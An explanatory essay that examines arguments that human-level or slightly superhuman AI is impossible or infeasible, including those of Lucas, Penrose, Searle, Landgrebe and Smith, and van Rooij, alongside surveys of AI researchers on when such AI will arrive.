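# Is slightly superhuman AI too hard to build? The arguments, and what surveys of AI researchers say about when it will come

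## What do human-level and slightly superhuman AI mean, and what is in dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the broad range of intellectual abilities that humans have. A slightly superhuman AGI would do most intellectual work somewhat better than capable people, and a superintelligence would do almost all of it vastly better. Some philosophers and scientists think that building even a slightly superhuman AGI is impossible, or too hard to do in the foreseeable future. Others expect one within years or decades. Researchers have polled specialists about the date since 1972, and far more often since 2006.

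### Good's machine and Chalmers's three steps

Much of the interest in slightly superhuman AI comes from what might follow it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 text by Good and reports that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers.

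The argument for an explosion starts from a machine already far above us. As for how to build one, Good thought that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, offered a theory of the brain to help, and expected the first such machine to rely on vast artificial neural circuitry. The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the argument as a series of stages, beginning at the human level. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

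1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a ban.

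The "too hard" objection is that premise 1 or premise 2 is false. If nobody can build human-level AI, or if people can build it but nothing smarter, then no machine can start Good's loop. Chalmers calls this possibility "failure of takeoff", in which higher intelligence could exist but humans are not in a position to create it. People sometimes confuse this with the worry about diminishing returns, where a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Someone with that worry can accept that slightly superhuman AI will arrive and doubt only that it will lead to anything much greater.

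The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, objected on the website of the IEET, a futurist think tank, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them by comparison with humans and mice, and at first assumes that one scale of intelligence fits every system. Chalmers then shows how to drop that assumption. The argument requires only some ability, which might be programming, that people can build into a machine at a higher level than their own, and that brings a proportionate increase in the power to build still more of it. So an objector who wants to rule out an explosion has to show that machines will not overtake people at designing machines, and not just that they will lack some human talents.

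In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel put the threshold at the same place. They argue that an explosion can begin once an AGI is smart enough to understand and improve its own design. A machine with just enough general ability to run a household would not be enough, because progress would still depend on human thought. They separate the question of whether anyone can build this self-understanding AGI from the question of whether an explosion would follow, and they address only the second.

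### Four claims inside "too hard"

People who call slightly superhuman AI too hard may mean any of four things, and the evidence that bears on each is different.

People who say human-level AI is too hard to build may mean that no machine could ever reach that level, even with unlimited time and money. Human brains already produce human-level intelligence, so anyone who claims this needs to explain why no machine could do the same. Chalmers cites the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem (a result about the limits of formal systems of mathematics) that people surpass every machine. Chalmers thinks the most important remaining version of the claim is that nonphysical processes help to run the brain. A mathematical proof could support the claim, as could a discovery in physics or neuroscience that the brain does something no built device could reproduce. Another version is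 that human-level AI is possible but machines could become only slightly more intelligent than that. This would require evolution to have stopped at or near the upper limit of possible intelligence, which Chalmers thinks would be a surprising accident.

Or they may mean that it is infeasible: such a machine could exist, but finding or running it would take more computation, energy, data or time than any civilization could muster. One argument for the feasibility of AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it faster. Chalmers concedes that a critic can answer that evolution needed an enormously complex history, or an enormous amount of luck, that nobody could duplicate. The relevant evidence is quantitative: proofs that a problem needs at least a certain number of steps, estimates of the resources a brain-like search would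 need, and trends in the price of a given level of performance.

A weaker claim is that such AI is too hard for current methods, which will stall, though some other technique might not. Chalmers reads the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 criticism of AI as aimed at symbolic programs that follow rules, leaving open machines that work more like networks of neurons, even though it looks like a claim of impossibility. Researchers can test a claim of this kind by watching whether particular failures persist as developers add data, computing power and new kinds of training. The evidence goes out of date quickly because current methods change every few years.

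Finally, slightly superhuman AI may be far off only because so much work is left. Chalmers took roughly this view of human-level AI in 2010, writing that its arrival within three decades would be a surprise but giving it a better than even chance before 2100. Evidence on this claim includes rates of progress, the track records of earlier forecasts, and surveys of experts, though their value is uncertain.

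The four claims differ in strength, and an argument for a weak one does not support a strong one. For example, Chalmers admits that many confident predictions about AI have failed. These failures are decent evidence that AI was further off than its pioneers thought, or that their methods were wrong, but almost no evidence that AI is impossible. A working slightly superhuman system would refute all four claims.

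Surveys can also blur the distinctions. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference of AI researchers, that asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. "More than 50 years" and "never" each drew 41% of the answers. Those who chose "never" may have thought it impossible or infeasible, and the poll did not separate the two.

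### Where the definitions set the bar

Definitions of human-level AI differ in the work they cover, the people they compare the machine with, and how much they allow the machine to cost. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out that a machine that could imitate a person but cost ten billion dollars a year to run would be human-level in one sense but useless as a replacement worker.

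The 2009 survey at AGI-09, a conference for AGI specialists, used four milestones instead of one definition (full results in Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, *How long until human-level AI?*, 2011). The milestones were passing a Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human), solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), some participants asked which Turing test was meant, and the surveyors steered them toward an hour-long version because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one.

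Later surveys mostly used a single bar. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes a 2012–13 survey that set a low one, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts and colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, set a much higher one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Respondents were asked to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same test to occupations. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so HLMI and FAOL should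 arrive at nearly the same time, but respondents put them decades apart.

The newest definition in the table below comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and proven forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

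| Definition | Work covered | Human yardstick | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, third grade | Schoolchild's problems | Match a third-grader | None |
| AGI-09, Turing test | Conversation | Pass as a human | None |
| AGI-09, Nobel | Science | Match Nobel-quality work | None |
| AGI-09, superhuman | Intelligence in general | Exceed the human level | None |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | Match a typical human | None |
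| HLMI | Every task, physical ones included | Beat human workers | Below human cost |
| FAOL | Every occupation, physical ones included | Beat human workers | Below human cost |
| LEAP's AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Beat the 90th-percentile professional | Five times human cost |
| Loosemore and Goertzel | Broad human abilities, AGI design included | Compete with the best human intellects | None |

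HLMI is often called "human-level AI", which is misleading. A set of machines that beats human workers at every task is already above human level, so a forecast of HLMI is a forecast of slightly superhuman AI. If anything, it puts the date too late, because the definition includes wiring a house and performing surgery, and a machine could overtake people at intellectual work while robots still did both badly. The definition also refers to "machines", in the plural, so a large collection of specialized systems could satisfy it without any one of them being general.

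LEAP's AGI is also superhuman, at least in breadth. A good lawyer may outperform 90% of lawyers, but nobody also outperforms 90% of accountants, programmers and translators. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* likewise notes that only a large group of top experts, taken together, has expert ability in every field.

The word "slightly" is hard to apply because machine abilities are so uneven. AI Impacts argues that the first machine to equal humans at every mental skill would be much better than humans at many of them, because its weakest skill would be the last to reach human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which compares AI with a well-educated adult, found this unevenness in the models of the time. "Slightly superhuman" therefore describes a system's overall ability, and the system may be far better than people at some skills and worse at others. The term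 is clearer when applied to a single skill. *relative ability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, rates computer chess as equal to a strong amateur in 1991 (on a home computer), equal to exceptional humans just before 1996, and winning every time by 2006. Computers were therefore better than the best people but still beatable at some point between 1996 and 2006.

Some critics reject the whole vocabulary. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, for example, argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that "AGI" has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people selling it. Their argument gained some support in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) found that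 neither had named a definition or a test. The criticism applies less to the definitions of HLMI and LEAP's AGI, which specify tasks and costs, although "better than human workers" does not specify which workers.

### How to read a forecast

Survey forecasts pair a probability with a year. The 2023 ESPAI, for example, gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a table by AI Impacts puts the 90% point at 2186. These chances are cumulative, so the 50% includes the earlier 10%. The forecast therefore places 40% of the probability between 2027 and 2047, another 40% in the 139 years after that, and the last 10% later still. The median is 2047, meaning HLMI is as likely to arrive by then as after, but a single year is a poor summary of such a wide spread. If HLMI did not arrive by 2027, that would not refute the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

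"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group. If three people name 2035, 2050 and 2150, the median is 2050, but the one late answer pulls the average up to about 2078. Grace and colleagues calculated the ESPAI's 2047 in a third way. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. They used gamma distributions, which always rise to 100% eventually, so a respondent who thinks HLMI is impossible can only be counted as expecting it very late.

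The ESPAI and LEAP forecasts are also conditional. ESPAI respondents answered the HLMI question on the assumption that science continues without major disruption, much like Chalmers's "absent defeaters", so the figures leave out risks such as a war that halts research. In LEAP, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming that happens, named 2050 as the median year. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% of 50%), and would not put it at 50% until some years later.

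## Is there a reason in principle why machines could not match human intelligence?

The strongest of the "too hard" claims is that human-level AI is impossible in principle. Its best-known defenders are Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who both argue from Gödel's theorem. People often cite the philosopher John Searle alongside them, although his argument is about something else. More recently, Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith have also argued for the claim. The main argument against it is that a brain is a physical object, so a good enough simulation of one would be as intelligent as a person.

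### Lucas and the sentence a machine cannot prove

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all explicit enough for a computer to apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. For any such system, he constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in this system". If the system proved that sentence, it could also prove that the sentence is provable. This would contradict the sentence, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

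Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, built an argument against mechanical minds on this result:

1. A machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions, so whatever it can put forward as true corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, that system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot put forward as true.
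3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

Lucas argues that giving the machine the missing sentence as a new axiom produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. He says the same happens if engineers build in a routine for adding such sentences forever. He compares the dispute to a game in which the believer in mechanical minds first names a machine, and Lucas then finds a sentence that machine cannot prove.

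The trouble is in step 3. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a machine could prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A person whose mind was such a system could see the truth of Gödel sentences for simpler systems but could not prove the Gödel sentence for their own mind, and that may well be our situation.

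Lucas knew of this objection and credits versions of it to Hartley Rogers and Hilary Putnam. He grants that people contradict themselves but says that they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. He adds that we must assume our own consistency in order to think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* answers that we may have to assume we are consistent and still be wrong, and that a contradiction could lie so deep in someone's beliefs that they never draw conclusions from it. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. Mathematicians repaired it, as he would expect, but until then they had trusted an inconsistent system.

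In a separate objection, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that nobody can write down a system's Gödel sentence without understanding the system in detail, and that the system behind a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Lucas's argument would then show only that either no formal system matches human arithmetic, or one does and nobody can understand it. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel similarly concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believes Gödel thought there were no such problems, but Gödel's theorem does not rule them out.

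C. H. Whiteley's 1962 reply, the shortest, uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, while everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody would conclude from this that other people have a mental power that Lucas lacks.

The argument still has defenders, but logicians have judged it harshly in recent papers. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* (Rucker, 2020) calls it "a thoroughly dead horse". *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) sets out a formal refutation and holds that Gödel's theorems alone do not imply that minds are not mechanical.

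Even if Lucas's argument were sound, it would not rule out slightly superhuman AI. He allows that a machine might outdo people in nearly all respects, and that the question it cannot answer may be trivial. He also accepts that a sufficiently complicated artefact might start to have a mind of its own, though he would no longer call it a machine. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 do not refute him, because a computer-checked proof is a derivation in a formal system, which is what he thought machines could produce.

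### Penrose and physics beyond computation

Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His first conclusion in the later book, more careful than Lucas's, is that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning one that yields only truths. Chalmers agrees but sees no threat to AI in this, because people might run on a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

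Penrose tries to close that gap by arguing that if our reasoning came from a set of axioms and rules, we could see that each axiom was true and each rule valid, and so know that the whole system was sound. Chalmers replies that the algorithm might look nothing like a set of axioms. It could be a simulation of an entire brain, or a neural network, that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as hard to understand as the brain itself. Later AI development supports this reply, since today's leading systems are large neural networks that even their builders only partly understand.

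*Shadows of the Mind* also contains another argument, which most commentators missed. In Chalmers's simplified version it runs:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F".
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence. Yet if I am F and know it, I can do no more than F′ can.
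5. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my powers of reasoning.

Chalmers found no obvious flaw here and eventually concluded that the problem was the assumption "I know that I am sound". He argues that this belief leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the believer is a computer. He assumes a reasoner that can do arithmetic. Whenever it asserts A, it can also assert B(A), which means "I believe A", and it knows this about itself. It also knows that it believes whatever follows by simple logic from its other beliefs, and it asserts that it is consistent (not-B(false)). Gödel's technique provides a sentence G equivalent to not-B(G), or "I do not believe G".

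The reasoner can work out that if it believed G, it would believe both B(G) and not-B(G), which is a contradiction. It is certain that it believes no contradictions, so it concludes that it does not believe G. That is what G states, so it now believes G and has contradicted itself. None of these steps depends on the reasoner being a formal system. Certainty about our own soundness is enough to produce Penrose's contradiction, so it gives us no reason to reject the idea that we are formal systems.

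In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, Penrose (1996) replied that the reasoner can avoid this contradiction by claiming only that particular computations never halt, since G is not a claim of that kind. He illustrates this with an imaginary reasoner that by definition gets every such claim right and can trust itself without contradiction. That seems correct, but it does not show that human mathematicians are as reliable. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that a faulty proof of the four-color theorem, published in 1879, was not refuted until 1890. Penrose says that such errors are correctable and that he is concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle. But it is still in doubt whether they could correct *every* error, even in principle.

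Penrose also asks how evolution could have produced an algorithm good enough for advanced mathematics when our ancestors had no use for such mathematics. He answers that evolution favored a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. But someone who thinks the mind is a computation can give the same answer and say that the capacity is computational.

If thought is not computation, something in the brain must do what no computer can, and Penrose looks for it in physics. In quantum theory, a particle can be in a combination of states, called a superposition, but a measurement finds only one of them. Penrose expects a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity to explain how a superposition becomes a single state, and he suspects that no algorithm could compute the outcome. He and Stuart Hameroff of the University of Arizona propose that this process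 occurs in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside cells. Proteins in the microtubules of thousands of neurons would enter a shared superposition, which would then become a single state, and the outcome would adjust the strengths of the connections between the neurons.

Penrose says that much of this is conjecture. Nobody has found the theory, and he calls his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable "far from conclusive". He also accepts that it is hard to see how a superposition could last inside microtubules or spread from one neuron to the next. Stanley Klein, another commentator on the book, objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy. The philosopher Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, questioned whether a mathematical theorem could reveal anything about how mathematicians' bodies move. Everything a person ever writes is finite, so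 some program could print it. Penrose answered that a program with a stored reply to every possible question would need exponentially more memory than the person. That is a fair point about the size of one kind of program, but it suggests only that such a program is infeasible, not that AI is impossible.

Even if Penrose is right about the physics, engineers could try to build devices that use the same physics. Penrose himself said in an interview with Patel (1995), in *The ascendancy of man*, that if we knew how to harness it, we could in principle build a non-human device that is "genuinely intelligent", though not by computing. Chalmers makes the same reply in *The Singularity*. If Penrose's argument works, it rules out only a human-level *computer*. That would still matter a great deal for forecasts, because nearly all current AI research uses ordinary computers, and nobody can say when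 a machine based on undiscovered physics might arrive.

Penrose's view also has consequences that people can check. In 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" of the robot mathematician in his book. Chatbots now hold conversations of roughly that sort. He can respond with another remark from the same paper, that sensitive enough questioning will usually reveal a computer's lack of understanding. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' undated profile *Roger Penrose's singular mind* mentions one of his examples, symmetrical chess positions in which people see that the game must be a draw and computers do worse. But a list of particular failures is much weaker evidence than a theorem, and developers can work on each failure in turn.

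### Searle's Chinese room

In his 1980 argument, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes back other characters. His answers are so good that the people outside think a fluent speaker is in the room, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so running a program can never be enough to produce understanding. He calls what is missing intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something.

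A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say he would then be running a second mind without sharing its thoughts. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and it is hard to see how an experiment could, because Searle stipulates that the room answers exactly as a Chinese speaker would.

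Searle's argument has no bearing on the forecasts, because he grants that a program could answer as well as a person, which is what people who call AI impossible usually deny. The definitions of HLMI and LEAP's AGI concern only what systems can do and at what price. If the man in the room translated contracts better and more cheaply than human translators, he would meet the standard for that task without understanding any of the contracts. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections on LessWrong, quotes Chalmers's reply that, for the purposes of the singularity argument, we can measure intelligence entirely by behavior.

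Penrose and Searle both reject the idea that thinking is just computation, but they disagree about whether a computer could imitate everything a person does. Searle's argument allows for this. Penrose thinks it is impossible, which, as the London Review of Books' review of *Shadows of the Mind* explains, means that computers will never pass the Turing test. If Searle is right, machines may one day do all our intellectual work without understanding any of it. Their lack of understanding might matter for how we ought to treat them, but it would not delay their development.

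### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. This is the second edition of a book from 2022, and the core argument has not changed. Landgrebe and Smith give two reasons:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
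2. Nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that allows them to operate inside a computer.

The conclusion also depends on a third premise, that a computer could match human intelligence only by running a model of that kind.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor praised the rigor of the book's first edition, and the reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* chose it after looking for the best technical book-length argument against imminent AI catastrophe. Few people would dispute premise 1, but the other two premises are much less secure.

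Premise 2 is plausible if "model" means a model that predicts exactly what a given brain will do. Many complex systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start soon become large ones. This is why nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year. But a chaotic system can still be easy to compute. One example is the rule x → 4x(1 − x), which turns any number between 0 and 1 into another. If the rule is applied repeatedly to two typical starting numbers that differ by a millionth, the resulting sequences have nothing visibly in common after about twenty steps. Yet a one-line program can run the rule, and the values in both sequences are spread over the range in the same proportions. Similarly, a weather simulation that fails to predict next year's storms can still produce realistic ones. To match human intelligence, a machine would have to think as well as people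 do, but it would not have to predict what any particular person will think next.

A defender could point out that brains are harder to model than the weather, because they keep rewiring themselves and respond to an endlessly varied world. But a program can also change itself and take in new information, so these differences don't show that no model could work.

As for the third premise, chess programs beat the best players without containing a model of a grandmaster's brain. Today's chatbots write and translate fluently, although one of the book's chapters argues that machines will not master human language. Developers built them by training networks on huge amounts of text, without a mathematical theory of the human speaker. Landgrebe and Smith could say that this is not mastery, but then they need a test that the machines fail, and whether machines can pass it is a question about performance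 that people can settle by trying.

Smith has also described the barrier in weaker terms. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), he says that overcoming it would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. Such a revolution may be very unlikely, but mathematicians did invent calculus. If new mathematics could remove the barrier, it does not make human-level AI impossible in principle.

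### The argument from brain emulation

An emulation of a brain is a simulation of its internal workings that is detailed enough to reproduce its behavior. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers uses the idea to argue that human-level AI is possible. Without his claims about timing, the argument is:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. A computer could simulate that system closely enough to reproduce its behavior.
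3. A computer that did so would have human-level intelligence.
4. So a computer could have human-level intelligence.

Rejecting premise 1 requires holding that human thought depends on something outside physics. Injuries and drugs change how people think, which shows that thought depends on the brain, although it does not prove that nothing else is involved. No experiment has found neurons breaking the known laws of physics. Even Penrose (1990) accepts this premise, writing that minds are features of the activity of brains and that brains are part of the physical world.

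Premise 2 is the most open to doubt, and Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith all reject it. Ordinary quantum effects would not refute it because, as far as anyone knows, a conventional computer can approximate any quantum process to whatever accuracy is required, though this may take an enormous amount of computation. Where quantum theory gives only probabilities, the computer can draw random numbers. The brain would be impossible to simulate only if something like Penrose's undiscovered theory were true. A digital computer would also have to round off the brain's continuously varying quantities, such as voltages. But neurons are noisy, and rounding errors much smaller than the noise should make no difference to how well a brain works.

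Nobody knows how detailed a simulation of the brain would have to be. Simulating each neuron as a simple unit might be enough, or the simulation might have to track the chemistry inside every cell. If the known laws of physics hold in the brain, some level of detail is enough, and the uncertainty is about how much computing power it would take.

Searle would deny premise 3 if "intelligence" includes understanding. He would say that a simulated brain understands nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. The comparison fails for performance, because we want information from intellectual work. A simulated calculator gives real answers, and a simulated mathematician would give real proofs. The emulation would need some substitute for a body to let it read and write, but that is a much smaller demand.

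The argument is therefore good but not conclusive, because it assumes that the brain does not use non-computable physics. If the brain does, it may still be possible to build a machine that uses the same physics.

Even a sound version of the argument would establish very little about the future. Premise 2 would be true even if the computer had to be the size of a planet and took a million years to simulate one conversation. The argument doesn't show how to make the brain scan that an emulation would start from, or whether the necessary computation is feasible. It also supports only human-level intelligence, since a faithful copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. In his version, Chalmers adds that the emulation will come "before long", which depends on how fast scanning, neuroscience and computing improve.

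## Could human-level AI be possible but too hard to build?

The argument from brain emulation doesn't establish how much computation, data and knowledge it would take to build a human-level machine. Some critics think it would take more than any civilization could obtain. Others think only that present methods lack an essential idea, or that developers will run short of training text and electricity before they build such a machine.

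### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second 40,000 years. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose answers are quick to check, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no method solves any NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

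Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that building a human-like mind by machine learning is intractable in this sense. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves as people do must exist. But they deny that anyone could find such a program from data in a realistic time.

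Their theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, whose working conditions are far better than any real engineer's. The data on human behavior contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation s is a string of n bits, and each behavior is a string of bits from a set B. For every situation there is a smaller set, Bₛ, of things a person might do in it. Ingenia can draw as many pairs of situation and behavior as time allows from a distribution D, and has room for a program of length K at most. The task is to find a program A, within that length, for which

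Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of a random guess, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat it. If people might do 2 of 1,000 possible things in a situation, a random guess is right 0.2% of the time, and A has to do only a little better. The margin can shrink as situations grow more complex, though no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Ingenia can also fail often, as long as its chance of finding such a program meets the same condition.

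To show that even this modest task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The input is a set of n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1. Either an efficient program of length k or less is guaranteed to predict every label, or no program of that length predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to determine which is true. Although the two cases are very different, they are hard to tell apart because a short program can fit the data perfectly and still be extremely hard to find.

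The proof then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviors, set K equal to k, and let M learn from them.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
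5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So M does not exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that human-like AI within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely, and that existing systems are "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They also don't think engineers could build a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly learn each part and quickly join the parts together, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

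### The gap between human behavior and arbitrary data

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) found that the proof uses the letter D for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behavior. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method that learns well from human behavior might learn nothing from the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance, so there is no reason to expect step 2 to work.

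The step does work if M has to learn "regardless of the distribution", as the appendix to the original paper requires. But then the theorem is about learning any efficiently computable pattern from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s is infeasible. That result doesn't show that human behavior is one of the patterns that are infeasible to learn.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. If "situation" means a photograph and "behavior" means its label, every line of the proof still holds, and learning to label ImageNet would be intractable. Neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof also applies to sorting pictures into light and dark ones, which is trivial, so one can't defend it by saying that neural networks managed an intractable task.

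Human behavior is much more orderly than an arbitrary distribution. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess. This order removes the reason for thinking that a machine can't learn human behavior, though it doesn't prove that a machine can. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia's ideal conditions make their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy answers that they made the task easier in some ways (perfect data) and possibly much harder in another (any distribution), so their result doesn't bound the difficulty of the real task in either direction.

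One idea for repairing the proof starts from the fact that a patient person with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure. That includes cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work out the rule from examples. Some human behavior would then be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that the data might include the person's intermediate steps, which would make learning easier, or a computer program for the same procedure. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, no machine can predict the result, but neither could another human. A repair would have to start from a mathematical definition of "human-like" and find unlearnable behavior that matters.

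It would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning system quicker to pick up some patterns than others. No learner does better than the rest across all possible problems, but for any particular problem some learner does well. For example, networks designed for images learn unusually easily from natural photographs. Perhaps no suitable bias for general intelligence exists, or one exists but people will never find it. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

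Guerzhoy's objection shows that the theorem fails to establish a result about human minds. Even a repaired theorem would leave part of the question open, because it would concern machines that behave *like* people, and a system could meet the definitions of HLMI or LEAP's AGI while making choices very unlike a person's.

Van Rooij and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems seemed human-like in casual tests but failed stricter ones, which they say is what their theorem predicts. But one would also expect this of a young technology that is improving. They also hold that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it hard enough, so it is difficult to see what result would count against their view.

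### Why hard problems often turn out to be manageable

Suppose some part of intelligence involves an NP-hard problem. The standard example is the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities, there are about 60 million billion possible routes. Yet Gwern reports in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that programs have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

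These programs are consistent with the theory. NP-hardness concerns finding exact answers with a method that works on every input, including the worst case, and practical work seldom needs all of that. Delivery companies use ordinary maps rather than worst-case ones, and a route 1% too long is fine. Programmers can exploit regularities in their own data. They can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees poorly to follow.

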